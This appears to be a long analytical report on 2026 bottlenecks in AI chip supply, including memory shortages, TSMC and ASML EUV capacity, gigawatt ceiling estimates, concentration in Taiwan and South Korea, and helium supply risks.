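The same three companies make the memory for phones and PCs. They process wafers in dust-free clean rooms, where space is limited, and they have moved much of that space to HBM. AI data centres also buy large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers and NAND flash for storage. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to a December 2026 forecast by the market research firm IDC (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

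| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | about 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | about $585 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |

Much of this fall has already happened. Smartphone shipments fell a record 22% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The outlook has also worsened quickly. In February, IDC (2026) still expected the phone market to grow by 1.9% in 2027.

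Cheap phones account for the whole decline. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Subtracting these from the totals shows that shipments of more expensive phones would rise slightly, from roughly 740 million to 770 million, probably because some models that used to cost less than $200 will cost more. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average price also rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no phone becomes more expensive. The 28.7% rise therefore overstates how much more a buyer would pay for the same phone. People who can only afford a cheap phone are affected most.

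IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, since manufacturers will probably give new capacity to AI and servers first.

### Why memory makers hold back

SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, which would normally be a strong reason to build as fast as possible. Its M15X factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first clean room at its new Yongin site is due to open in early 2027. When it reported second-quarter results, the company planned to invest nearly 50 trillion won (over $30 billion) in 2026, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*, and it expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

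But it also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly twice what it planned to invest, so money does not limit its expansion. Some customers have reportedly even offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines.

The delay is partly due to the years it takes to build a factory and partly due to manufacturers' caution. A memory factory costs nearly as much to own when it is idle as when it is busy, so manufacturers keep producing when demand falls, and prices collapse, as they have in past downturns. SK Hynix is limiting this risk by putting up buildings early but opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines only as demand appears. There are only three large suppliers, so each also knows that expanding would lower the price of everything it already sells.

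SK Hynix said in October that higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). This implies that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, so manufacturers had less reason to convert more wafers to HBM.

The new contracts should make expansion less risky. They typically last five years, keep prices within an agreed range and require deposits, so customers bear part of the loss if demand falls short. The industry is moving away from its boom-and-bust pattern for now, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*. But the contracts leave up to half of SK Hynix's capacity exposed to the market, and they have not yet been through a downturn. SK Hynix also warns that building more factories does not automatically increase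 supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer manufacturing processes now add fewer bits than they used to (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

### Ways round the shortage

ASE and Amkor, which package chips for many manufacturers, have taken packaging orders that TSMC could not fill. Zeng (2026) attributes ASE's recent growth mainly to this spillover. A chip designer that sends work to them has to qualify a second production line, and the process is harder to control because materials from different suppliers bend and expand differently with heat.

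Intel offers a different technology, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange data, instead of placing everything on one large interposer. Intel says the latest version can already make packages more than 6 times the reticle limit and will exceed 12 times by 2028, which is close to what TSMC plans. But companies settle most chip designs one to three years before production, so a designer can't easily move an existing chip to EMIB. EMIB also needs substrates, which are scarce too.

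TSMC is developing a packaging process that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, which would waste less space with very large packages. Pilot production is due in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, too late to help with the current shortage.

None of these options produces more memory. If HBM supply is what limits chip production, extra packaging capacity adds no chips, and designers have to use less HBM in each chip to increase output.

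Chip companies can build more chips from a limited supply of memory by using shorter stacks. The DRAM dies for one million 12-layer stacks are enough for 1.5 million 8-layer stacks. SK Hynix says some customers are doing this, and that newer dies, which hold more data, will make up for much of the lost capacity. If each die held a third more, an 8-layer stack would hold 89% as much as a 12-layer one. Without denser dies, it would hold a third less. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, and a one-third cut would leave 13.8. A company whose models and stored results fill the original rack would then need 50% more GPUs to hold them.

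Another option is to use chips without HBM for part of the work. During prefill, the stage in which a model reads the prompt, it processes many tokens together and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* argues that expensive HBM is wasted on this stage, and describes the Rubin CPX, a chip that Nvidia designed for it. Such a chip is much less suitable for writing the answer, so a data centre also needs chips with HBM. If the mix doesn't match its users' requests, some of the chips sit idle.

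Developers can also reduce the memory a model needs. Storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the space they need, but can make the model's answers less accurate. Developers can also compress the results a model stores while it works, or move them to cheaper, slower memory. SK Hynix is developing flash products to hold these results, but using them would increase demand for flash, and AI buyers have already secured much of the supply.

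## Wafers, factories and lithography machines

Epoch AI found that AI chips used only about a tenth of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. AI chip designers that needed more wafers could therefore outbid the makers of phone and PC chips. This is becoming harder as AI chips move to TSMC's 3nm process and, later, to 2nm.

### Competition for 3nm wafers

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use a 4nm process, so they did not compete directly with the newest phone chips for wafers. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said Apple took the vast majority of TSMC's 3nm wafers in 2025 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel). Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUv7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3nm, as do many of the CPUs and networking chips in the same racks. Apple is moving to 2nm, which frees some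 3nm wafers, but several large AI customers want them at once.

Who gets wafers depends on more than money. Patel says TSMC has not raised its prices the way memory makers have, and that it prefers customers whose demand looks stable. For example, it would rather make Amazon's ordinary server CPUs than Amazon's AI chips. Nvidia did well because it ordered early and signed non-cancellable contracts. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to have more than 70% of 3nm capacity by 2027. When Google asked for many more TPUs in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain.

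Phones still have some capacity to give up to AI chips, though Patel also thinks that phones and PCs have none left. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68%, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. But the remaining gain is small. If TSMC gave every smartphone wafer to high-performance computing, that category would grow by about 31%, assuming revenue is a fair guide to wafers. Nvidia's use of silicon grew 1.8-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and at that pace it would grow by 31% in less than six months.

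### TSMC's 3nm and 2nm capacity

TSMC publishes each node's share of wafer revenue, but not how many wafers it can process at each node. In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm accounted for 33% of wafer revenue and 2nm for 8%. In October TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

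TSMC normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). The dates below come from TSMC's October results call, which 张 transcribes in Chinese in *台积电法说会*.

| New 3nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory on the site) | Third quarter of 2027 |
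| Tainan, Taiwan (a further factory) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory on the site) | 2028 |

None of these factories adds wafers in 2026. For now, TSMC is converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to 3nm, moving work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines, and trying to get more wafers out of the machines it has. Conversion reduces capacity for 5nm and its 4nm variant, which are also in demand for AI. ASML's customers are buying machines to expand those nodes too.

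TSMC's 2nm process entered volume production in late 2025, and the company expects its yearly 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027. Phones use most of this capacity at first, and AI chips will follow. TSMC plans to start volume production of its next node, A14, in 2028, so the new nodes will compete with 3nm for machines and engineers.

### Building a factory

A chip factory takes two to three years to build, Patel says, while Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months. The chipmaker first needs a site with permits and plenty of electricity and water. It then puts up the building and its clean room on foundations that damp vibration. Suppliers install the machines and connect them to gas, water and power. Finally, engineers run test wafers, trace defects to particular steps and adjust the process until enough of the dies work.

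TSMC expects its second Arizona factory to take at least 15 months to go from a finished building to volume production, even though it already runs the same process in volume elsewhere. Focus Taiwan reported that construction was complete by April 2026. TSMC was still moving machines in that October, and it expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

Production also starts slowly. Three quarters after 2nm entered volume production, it accounted for only 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue. Early wafers are also expensive, because a new line's machines cost as much as a mature line's but produce fewer good dies. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of the 2nm ramp.

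TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. It is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. It has committed $265 billion to its Arizona site, though that pays for many buildings over many years. Money doesn't seem to be limiting the company, which had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that equipment was in tight supply.

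### What an EUV machine does

The EUV lithography machine is the scarcest piece of that equipment. Patel says a 3nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which need EUV light. The rest use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. To make it, the machine releases tiny droplets of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread and shape the droplet, and the third makes it so hot that it gives off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors. The light bounces off the photomask and lands on the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions as the machine scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres, and it repeats this scan dozens of times to cover the wafer. Each pattern has to line up with the ones below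 it to within about 3 nanometres, even though the wafer has been through dozens of other steps in between.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. That comes to

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year.

A factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month at 3nm needs 7.2 million EUV exposures a year, which takes about 12 machines. Each machine costs $300 million to $400 million, so the factory would spend around $4 billion on EUV machines alone.

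### How many machines ASML can make

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard ("low-NA") machines that year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In March, Patel had expected 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, so ASML may reach that level about two years sooner than he thought.

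Demand has grown even faster. In July ASML's managers described the plan for 2027 as a fair balance between supply and demand, but in October the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML is now trying to expand by more than 30% in 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

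Fouquet told investors that ASML could reach 110 machines in its existing clean rooms, as Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) records. Getting enough components is harder. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another site in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask, and factories in Europe make the wafer stage and the optics. Each site has its own suppliers, and the whole chain may include more than ten thousand companies.

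The optics are particularly hard to scale up. The German company Zeiss makes them, and Patel says each machine has about 18 mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes about 1,170 mirrors, and building 110 would take almost 2,000. A small flaw in the shape of a mirror, or in the many thin layers that coat it, can ruin the image. Few people know how to make these mirrors, and training more takes years. Delivery also takes many months, because ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, and then rebuilds and retests it.

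Wafer capacity grows faster than the number of machines because newer models are faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 30% more machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments did. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in factories, which may add capacity sooner than new machines can.

TSMC competes with memory makers for these machines. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's new-system sales in the second quarter of 2026, and ASML expected its memory sales to grow by more than 75% over the year, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. DRAM makers are also replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure, which is cheaper but uses more EUV capacity. Efforts to end the memory shortage will therefore leave fewer machines for logic.

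### From EUV machines to gigawatts

The number of EUV machines puts a rough ceiling on how many AI chips the industry can make. The calculation below estimates that ceiling for 2030, in gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity that one year's chips could fill. It assumes that every EUV machine is used only for AI chips, and that those chips resemble Rubin.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
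| Machines in use in 2030 | 275 at the start of 2026; ASML adds 65, 85, 110 and 110 by the end of 2029, and another 110 that run for half of 2030 | 700 |
| Exposures per year | 591,000 per machine | 414 million |
| GPUs per GW | 2.8 kW each, including the rest of the data centre | 357,000 |
| GPUs per 3nm wafer | 40 working dies, two per GPU | 20 |
| 3nm wafers per GW | 357,000 ÷ 20 | 17,900 |
| Logic exposures per GW | 20 per wafer | 0.36 million |
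| Exposures for memory and 5nm chips, per GW | Patel's estimate | 0.9 million |
| Ceiling | 414 million ÷ 1.26 million | about 330 GW a year |

The starting fleet is the midpoint of Patel's range of 250 to 300. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of Rubin's size, and the figure of 40 working dies is a guess at the yield. The 2.8 kW figure is for Nvidia's B300.

Patel arrives at 200 GW with the same number of machines. He estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, which together take about 2 million EUV exposures, or three and a half machines working for a year. Almost all of the difference between 200 and 330 GW comes from his 3nm wafer count, which is about three times the table's. He doesn't explain how he got this number. It probably includes the CPUs and networking chips in each rack, but those seem unlikely to account for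 the whole difference, so he may also assume a lower yield. His number could be closer to the truth, since he has detailed data on orders and the table leaves out the CPUs and networking chips.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Ceiling (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 330 |
| ASML's output keeps growing 30% a year after 2028 | 360 |
| ASML's output stays at 65 machines a year | 270 |
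| Machines average 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 440 |
| A gigawatt needs 55,000 3nm wafers | 210 |
| AI gets half of all EUV exposures | 165 |
| AI gets a quarter of all EUV exposures | 80 |

AI's share of the exposures matters most. It cannot reach 100% unless the world stops making new phones and PCs, and it is far below that now. Patel expected data centres in America to add about 20 GW in 2026. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 70 machines, a little under a quarter of the fleet. If AI got half of the exposures in 2030, the ceiling would be about 100 GW with Patel's wafer estimate and 165 GW with the one in the table.

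ASML's expansion has little effect by 2030, because most of the machines that will be running then already exist or are in its current plans. Making all the machines faster would help more. Patel omits this from his calculation for simplicity, but notes that ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. More light means shorter exposures, so his estimate of 200 GW may be too low.

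Several companies' ambitions already come close to these ceilings. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, and Elon Musk wants 100 GW a year in space. Together, these targets equal about three-quarters of Patel's 200 GW, not counting demand from other buyers.

Continuing the recent trend gives a similar result. The industry sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 1.3 billion H100e in 2030. A B300 needs about 1.1 kW per H100e, including the rest of the data centre. If efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, the chips sold in 2030 would draw about 260 GW. AI would then need roughly four-fifths of the world's EUV exposures under the table's assumptions, and more than the world's total under Patel's. Sales therefore seem unlikely to grow this fast through 2030 unless EUV machines become much faster or designers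 get much more computing power from each wafer. Patel expects lithography to become the main limit in 2028 or 2029, which fits these figures.

### Ways to raise the limit

Better chip designs are probably the most promising way to get more compute from the same number of exposures. Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, yet Patel says that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast per GPU at running certain large Chinese models when each user gets 100 tokens a second. Blackwell is only two or three times as fast at raw arithmetic. Most of the remaining gain comes from faster connections between chips, which require no extra EUV exposures on the logic die. The overall gain is much smaller for work that doesn't need such fast responses, and designers can't repeat it every year.

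Chipmakers could also return to older nodes. DUV machines alone can make 7nm chips, and Dwarkesh Patel argued in the interview that the loss of performance might be tolerable. Nvidia's 7nm A100, which has one logic die, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Each of the two dies in a Blackwell chip performs three to four times as many, partly because of its better design. If a modern design on 7nm delivered half as much compute per wafer as one on a newer node, old factories could add a lot of compute.

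Dylan Patel replied that this comparison makes the old node look better than it is. Large models run on many chips, and data moves much faster within a chip than between chips. The rate is tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, so less data has to cross the slow connections. Patel still thinks companies may return to 7nm if they become desperate enough for compute. His Blackwell example partly supports the case for older nodes, since it shows how much design can achieve without a new node, and a new 7nm chip could use some of the same ideas. But 7nm chips would use more electricity and would still need HBM. TSMC is also shifting some of its older capacity towards 3nm, so fewer old production lines will be available.

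ASML's newer "High-NA" EUV machines gather light over a wider angle and print finer patterns, so one exposure can replace several. They won't help TSMC much this decade, because it plans to adopt them only in 2030, when it expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough.

Intel already uses High-NA machines to print some layers of its 18A process for a portion of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors. An Intel executive said in ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* that this gives customers more output from the machines Intel already has. These PC processors are much smaller than Rubin's dies, so their production is little evidence of whether Intel could make large AI chips with a good yield.

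Samsung also makes advanced logic chips for other companies, but it is a major memory maker, and an EUV machine that prints its logic wafers isn't available for its DRAM. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, so if everyone else doubled their output, the total would rise by only about 10%. A designer that switched manufacturers would also have to adapt its chip to the new one's process, which could take a year or more.

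Intel and Samsung could help sooner by making chips for some of TSMC's other customers. Patel says Apple is talking to other manufacturers because TSMC has less room for it, and each phone chip made elsewhere frees part of a TSMC wafer for AI. This would ease a shortage of TSMC capacity but do much less for a shortage of EUV machines, which Intel and Samsung also have to buy from ASML.

The same is true of Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC is discussing using some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the factory. A new factory would also need EUV machines, and ASML had already sold almost all of its 2027 output by July.

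## Where chips are made and where they run

Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced parts of an AI chip, but about three-quarters of the world's new AI compute ends up in the United States.

Foreign ownership complicates the picture of where chips are made and where they run. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions. It links companies based in Switzerland to nine positions, but places work on Swiss territory in only one. Vietnam shows the opposite pattern, with its companies linked to one position and work on its territory linked to four. Neither where a company is based nor where the work takes place is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

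The table gives current figures for both maps. The sources are Bloomberg Economics (2026), which modelled a conflict over Taiwan; Akimitsu; Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*; and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data.

| Measure | Share of world total | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's capacity for the most advanced logic chips | 62% | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics |
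| South Korean companies' sales of HBM | 78 or 79% | 2025 | Calculated from Akimitsu |
| AI compute that went to the United States | 72% | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute that went to the United States | 78% | First half of 2026 | 何映辰 |
| AI compute that went to China, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute that five American hyperscalers own | 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

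Taiwan's 62% is lower than TSMC's roughly 90% share of advanced fabrication, probably because the total used to calculate the 62% includes factories where Intel and Samsung make their own chips. Dependence on Taiwan is closer to complete for AI chips, because nearly all advanced ones are packaged there.

The Korean figure follows from Akimitsu's concentration index for HBM. SK Hynix has 57% of the market, and the index of 4,174 fits only if the other two companies, one of which is Samsung, have 22% and 21% (57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174). These are shares by company, not by country, but SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM mainly in Korea.

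The hyperscalers' share has risen from 63% in early 2024. This share measures ownership, and Epoch AI points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. A chip can be in one country, belong to a company in a second and serve users in a third.

### How customs records show where chips go

Companies seldom publish where they have installed their chips. Analysts can look for large data centres, but this misses small sites and works badly in secretive countries. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has only three of the 60 or so largest AI sites in the world. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data on such systems as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

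Epoch AI's chip-import database starts from trade instead. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains. Taiwan is a convenient place to start counting, since almost every advanced AI chip leaves from there. Many chips then stop in another country, where a manufacturer builds them into servers. The basic accounting for each country is

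compute added = imports − re-exports + domestic production

If a country imports servers with 100,000 H100e of chips, sends on 30,000 and makes 10,000 itself, it has gained 80,000.

Trade records are hard to use for tracking chips. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so its net imports should be around 15% of world production. But it reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Most of the other imported chips arrive inside phones, computers and servers, which customs officers record under other headings. Anyone counting AI chips has to count servers too, and then estimate which chips are in them.

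Two countries' records of the same trade also don't always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers smuggling a plausible explanation. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would have placed the unrecorded servers in the wrong country.

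China's share also depends on the unit used. China has about 18% of AI chips but only 10% of the compute. If both figures cover the same chips, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The American share is probably more reliable, because even a large error in the Chinese count would change it by only a few percentage points.

### Why production clusters

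Cheap labour does not explain why chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan. Chip factories are so automated that labour accounts for less than 2% of production costs, according to a 2025 analysis on TechPowerUp. Equipment is the largest cost, and ASML's machines cost about the same everywhere.

Skill is a better explanation. When too many dies on a wafer fail, engineers have to work out which of hundreds of steps went wrong. Much of what they know comes from solving similar problems before, and they can't write all of it down. Even TSMC needs more than a year to get its second Arizona factory from a finished building to volume production.

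The need for nearby suppliers also makes it harder to build chip factories in new regions. A factory needs very pure chemicals, spare parts and technicians at short notice, and the companies that provide them set up near their biggest customers. A factory in a region without these suppliers has to wait for deliveries, and suppliers hesitate to move there for a single customer. Established manufacturers also benefit from scale, because a company that processes more wafers finds defects sooner and can lend experienced staff from one factory to another.

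These advantages took decades to build, and none of them depends on geology. Akimitsu finds that even advantages in minerals don't depend on it. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, but gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, which many countries have. For every mineral with reported reserves in the study, refining is more concentrated than the reserves. Governments can therefore change where production happens, though they may have to move several stages at once.

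TSMC's first factory in Arizona makes advanced logic wafers, including some for Nvidia's Blackwell. In 2025 Wccftech reported that TSMC was flying wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, because the United States had no suitable plant. According to TrendForce, many of the chips still went to Taiwan for packaging in mid-2026. TSMC had agreed in October 2024 to buy packaging services from Amkor, which was planning a plant in nearby Peoria. The two companies announced a further deal in June 2026, but InBusinessPHX's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain* gives early 2028 as the expected start of production at the plant. TSMC plans to have its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029.

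Flying Arizona wafers to Taiwan for packaging adds little to the cost of a chip, so companies have had little commercial reason to move packaging to Arizona quickly. But an Arizona wafer provides little security if it has to go to Taiwan before anyone can use it. Arizona's fabs also cannot yet make Rubin's 3nm logic dies. A Rubin chip fabricated and packaged in Arizona would still need HBM, most of which comes from South Korea.

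### If Taiwan stopped exporting chips

An invasion, a blockade or a severe earthquake could cut off Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg Economics doesn't expect a war soon but thinks the risk is growing. A war could stop the factories even if no missile hit them, because cyberattacks could cut their power, ships might not deliver their chemicals, and engineers might stay at home.

Deliveries of finished AI chips and work on about four months' worth of unfinished ones would stop at once. Arizona's factory could keep making dies but would have nowhere to package most of them. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the base dies of its newest HBM memory, so it could not make more stacks of that type once its stock of dies ran out.

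For a few months, AI companies might hardly notice, because many of the chips already sold are not yet in use. At the end of 2025 this reserve was about 4 to 8 million H100e, held in warehouses, server factories and unfinished data centres. Most of it would be outside Taiwan, and companies could still install it.

Replacing Taiwan's output would take far longer. Intel and Samsung can make advanced logic, but adapting the designs and producing the first substitutes would take perhaps a year and a half, and those would come in small numbers. Larger numbers would require new factories, which take two to three years to build, and new EUV machines. If half of the roughly 275 EUV machines in use at the start of 2026 were in Taiwan, replacing them at ASML's planned 2027 production rate would take more than a year and a half, with none left for memory makers or anyone else. A full recovery would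 probably take well over three years. If a blockade ended with the factories and their staff unharmed, exports could resume within months.

The chips already in data centres would keep working, and hardly any of them are in Taiwan, but the world would lose growth in AI compute. If sales rose 2.5-fold a year, the stock would go from about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 340 million at the end of 2028. If new supply stopped at the start of 2027, the stock would stay near 53 million, or fall to about 48 million by the end of 2028 if 5% of chips failed each year. That is roughly a sixth or a seventh of the compute expected by then. This overstates the gap somewhat, because other shortages would probably have slowed growth anyway and some production would continue outside Taiwan.

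A halt would also preserve the current distribution of compute for a while. The United States would still have most of it, and companies that own chips would have an advantage over those that had planned to buy or rent more. Owners would keep running old chips that they would otherwise have replaced.

### Estimates of the economic loss

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output. Output would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. These estimates depend on the assumptions below, which are listed with those for a blockade.

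| Assumption | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output of advanced electronics | 75% (outside China) | 60% |
| Fall in output of other industries that use chips | 65% (outside China) | 30% |
| Trade between the United States and China | Stops completely | 50% tariffs |
| Tariffs between China and US allies | 50% | 25% |
| Rise in financial uncertainty | 5 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |

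The model assumes that an industry's output falls in proportion to its chip supply. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. The loss could be much larger if some Taiwanese chips had no substitute. Bloomberg Economics puts the worst case, in which every industry that depends on chips shuts down, at over 15% of world output. Bloomberg Economics also assumes a full year of war, though it considers a few months more plausible, and it leaves out a cut-off of Chinese minerals and an unusually deep crash in AI shares.

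Less than half of the 9.6% loss would come from industries that use chips directly. They produce 5.3% of the world's value added, so even a 75% cut in the output of all of them would remove about 4%. The rest must come from effects on other industries, lost trade and falling markets, and chip factories outside Taiwan would do little to prevent much of that.

The Institute for Economics and Peace gives a similar figure for a war, $10 trillion, and estimates that a blockade would cost $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output, in the first year, according to Vision of Humanity. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and concludes that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages as the United States. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China's loss is only 1.7 times that of the United States, but that figure includes the effects of trade and finance.

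### Helium and other materials

Chip factories also depend on materials that come from only a few places. Helium carries heat away from wafers during manufacturing, and chipmakers have no substitute for it. Qatar produced just over a third of the world's helium in 2025, as a by-product of liquefied natural gas (DW). *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

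On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Qatar's main gas complex at Ras Laffan. Production stopped two days later, cutting the world's helium supply by about 30%. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the shortage was weeks away from affecting chip factories.

Chip output did not fall on that scale. Early in the crisis, The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* found no major chipmaker reporting production losses. TSMC announced record results in July for a quarter that fell entirely after the shutdown (Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*), and both TSMC and SK Hynix later reported record profits for the third quarter. These results rule out a large loss of output, but they could hide a small one, especially when prices are rising.

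Chipmakers had some protection against a helium shortage. Korean companies may have had up to six months of helium in stock. When helium is scarce, suppliers serve the most important industries first, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2026). Buyers also found other sources, and by July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

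The shortage raised helium prices. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest supplier of industrial gases, announced increases averaging over 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). But helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that the increases matter little. Akimitsu similarly argues that the danger with materials in general is running out, since even a large price rise barely changes the cost of the final product.

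A longer shortage could be worse. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that China expected the risk to last. Qatar's next large helium project is also at Ras Laffan, and sanctions restrict sales from a big new plant in Russia.

Supplies of other materials are similarly vulnerable. Neon, a gas used in the lasers of DUV lithography machines, ran short along with helium in 2022. South Korea buys 90% of its imported bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits, from Israel (Tom's Hardware). The South Korean government is monitoring 14 chipmaking materials that the war in the Middle East could affect. China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmakers need, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China (Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US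 chip industry’s reliance on China*). Companies can store several months' supply of a gas or a metal quite cheaply, so these weaknesses are easier to fix than the dependence on Taiwan's factories.

### New factories abroad

Governments and companies have announced enormous investments outside Taiwan, but most of the factories are not producing advanced chips yet.

| Place | Money or plan | In production by late 2026 | Next planned output |
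|---|---|---|---|
| United States (TSMC) | $265 billion committed | One factory | 3nm in late 2027; packaging in 2028 and 2029 |
| Japan (TSMC) | Two factories | One, for older chips | 3nm in 2028 |
| Europe (TSMC) | One factory, in Dresden | None | Older chips only |
| South Korea (SK Hynix) | Almost 50 trillion won in 2026 | A new memory factory, nearly at full capacity | Another from early 2027 |

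The United States has made the most progress in spreading advanced logic production. TSMC has increased its investment commitment there from $165 billion in 2025, but only the first of its Arizona factories is in production. Intel also makes its newest PC processors there. Campanella and Haigh (2025) cite an industry forecast that the United States will have almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below 10nm by 2032 if companies build what they have planned. In Europe, Intel cancelled a large factory in Magdeburg in 2025 after Germany had offered it billions of euros in subsidies.

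Japan also supports Rapidus, a new company that hopes to mass-produce 2nm chips but has never made any chip in volume. South Korea is already producing much more, but SK Hynix's new factories further concentrate memory chip production there.

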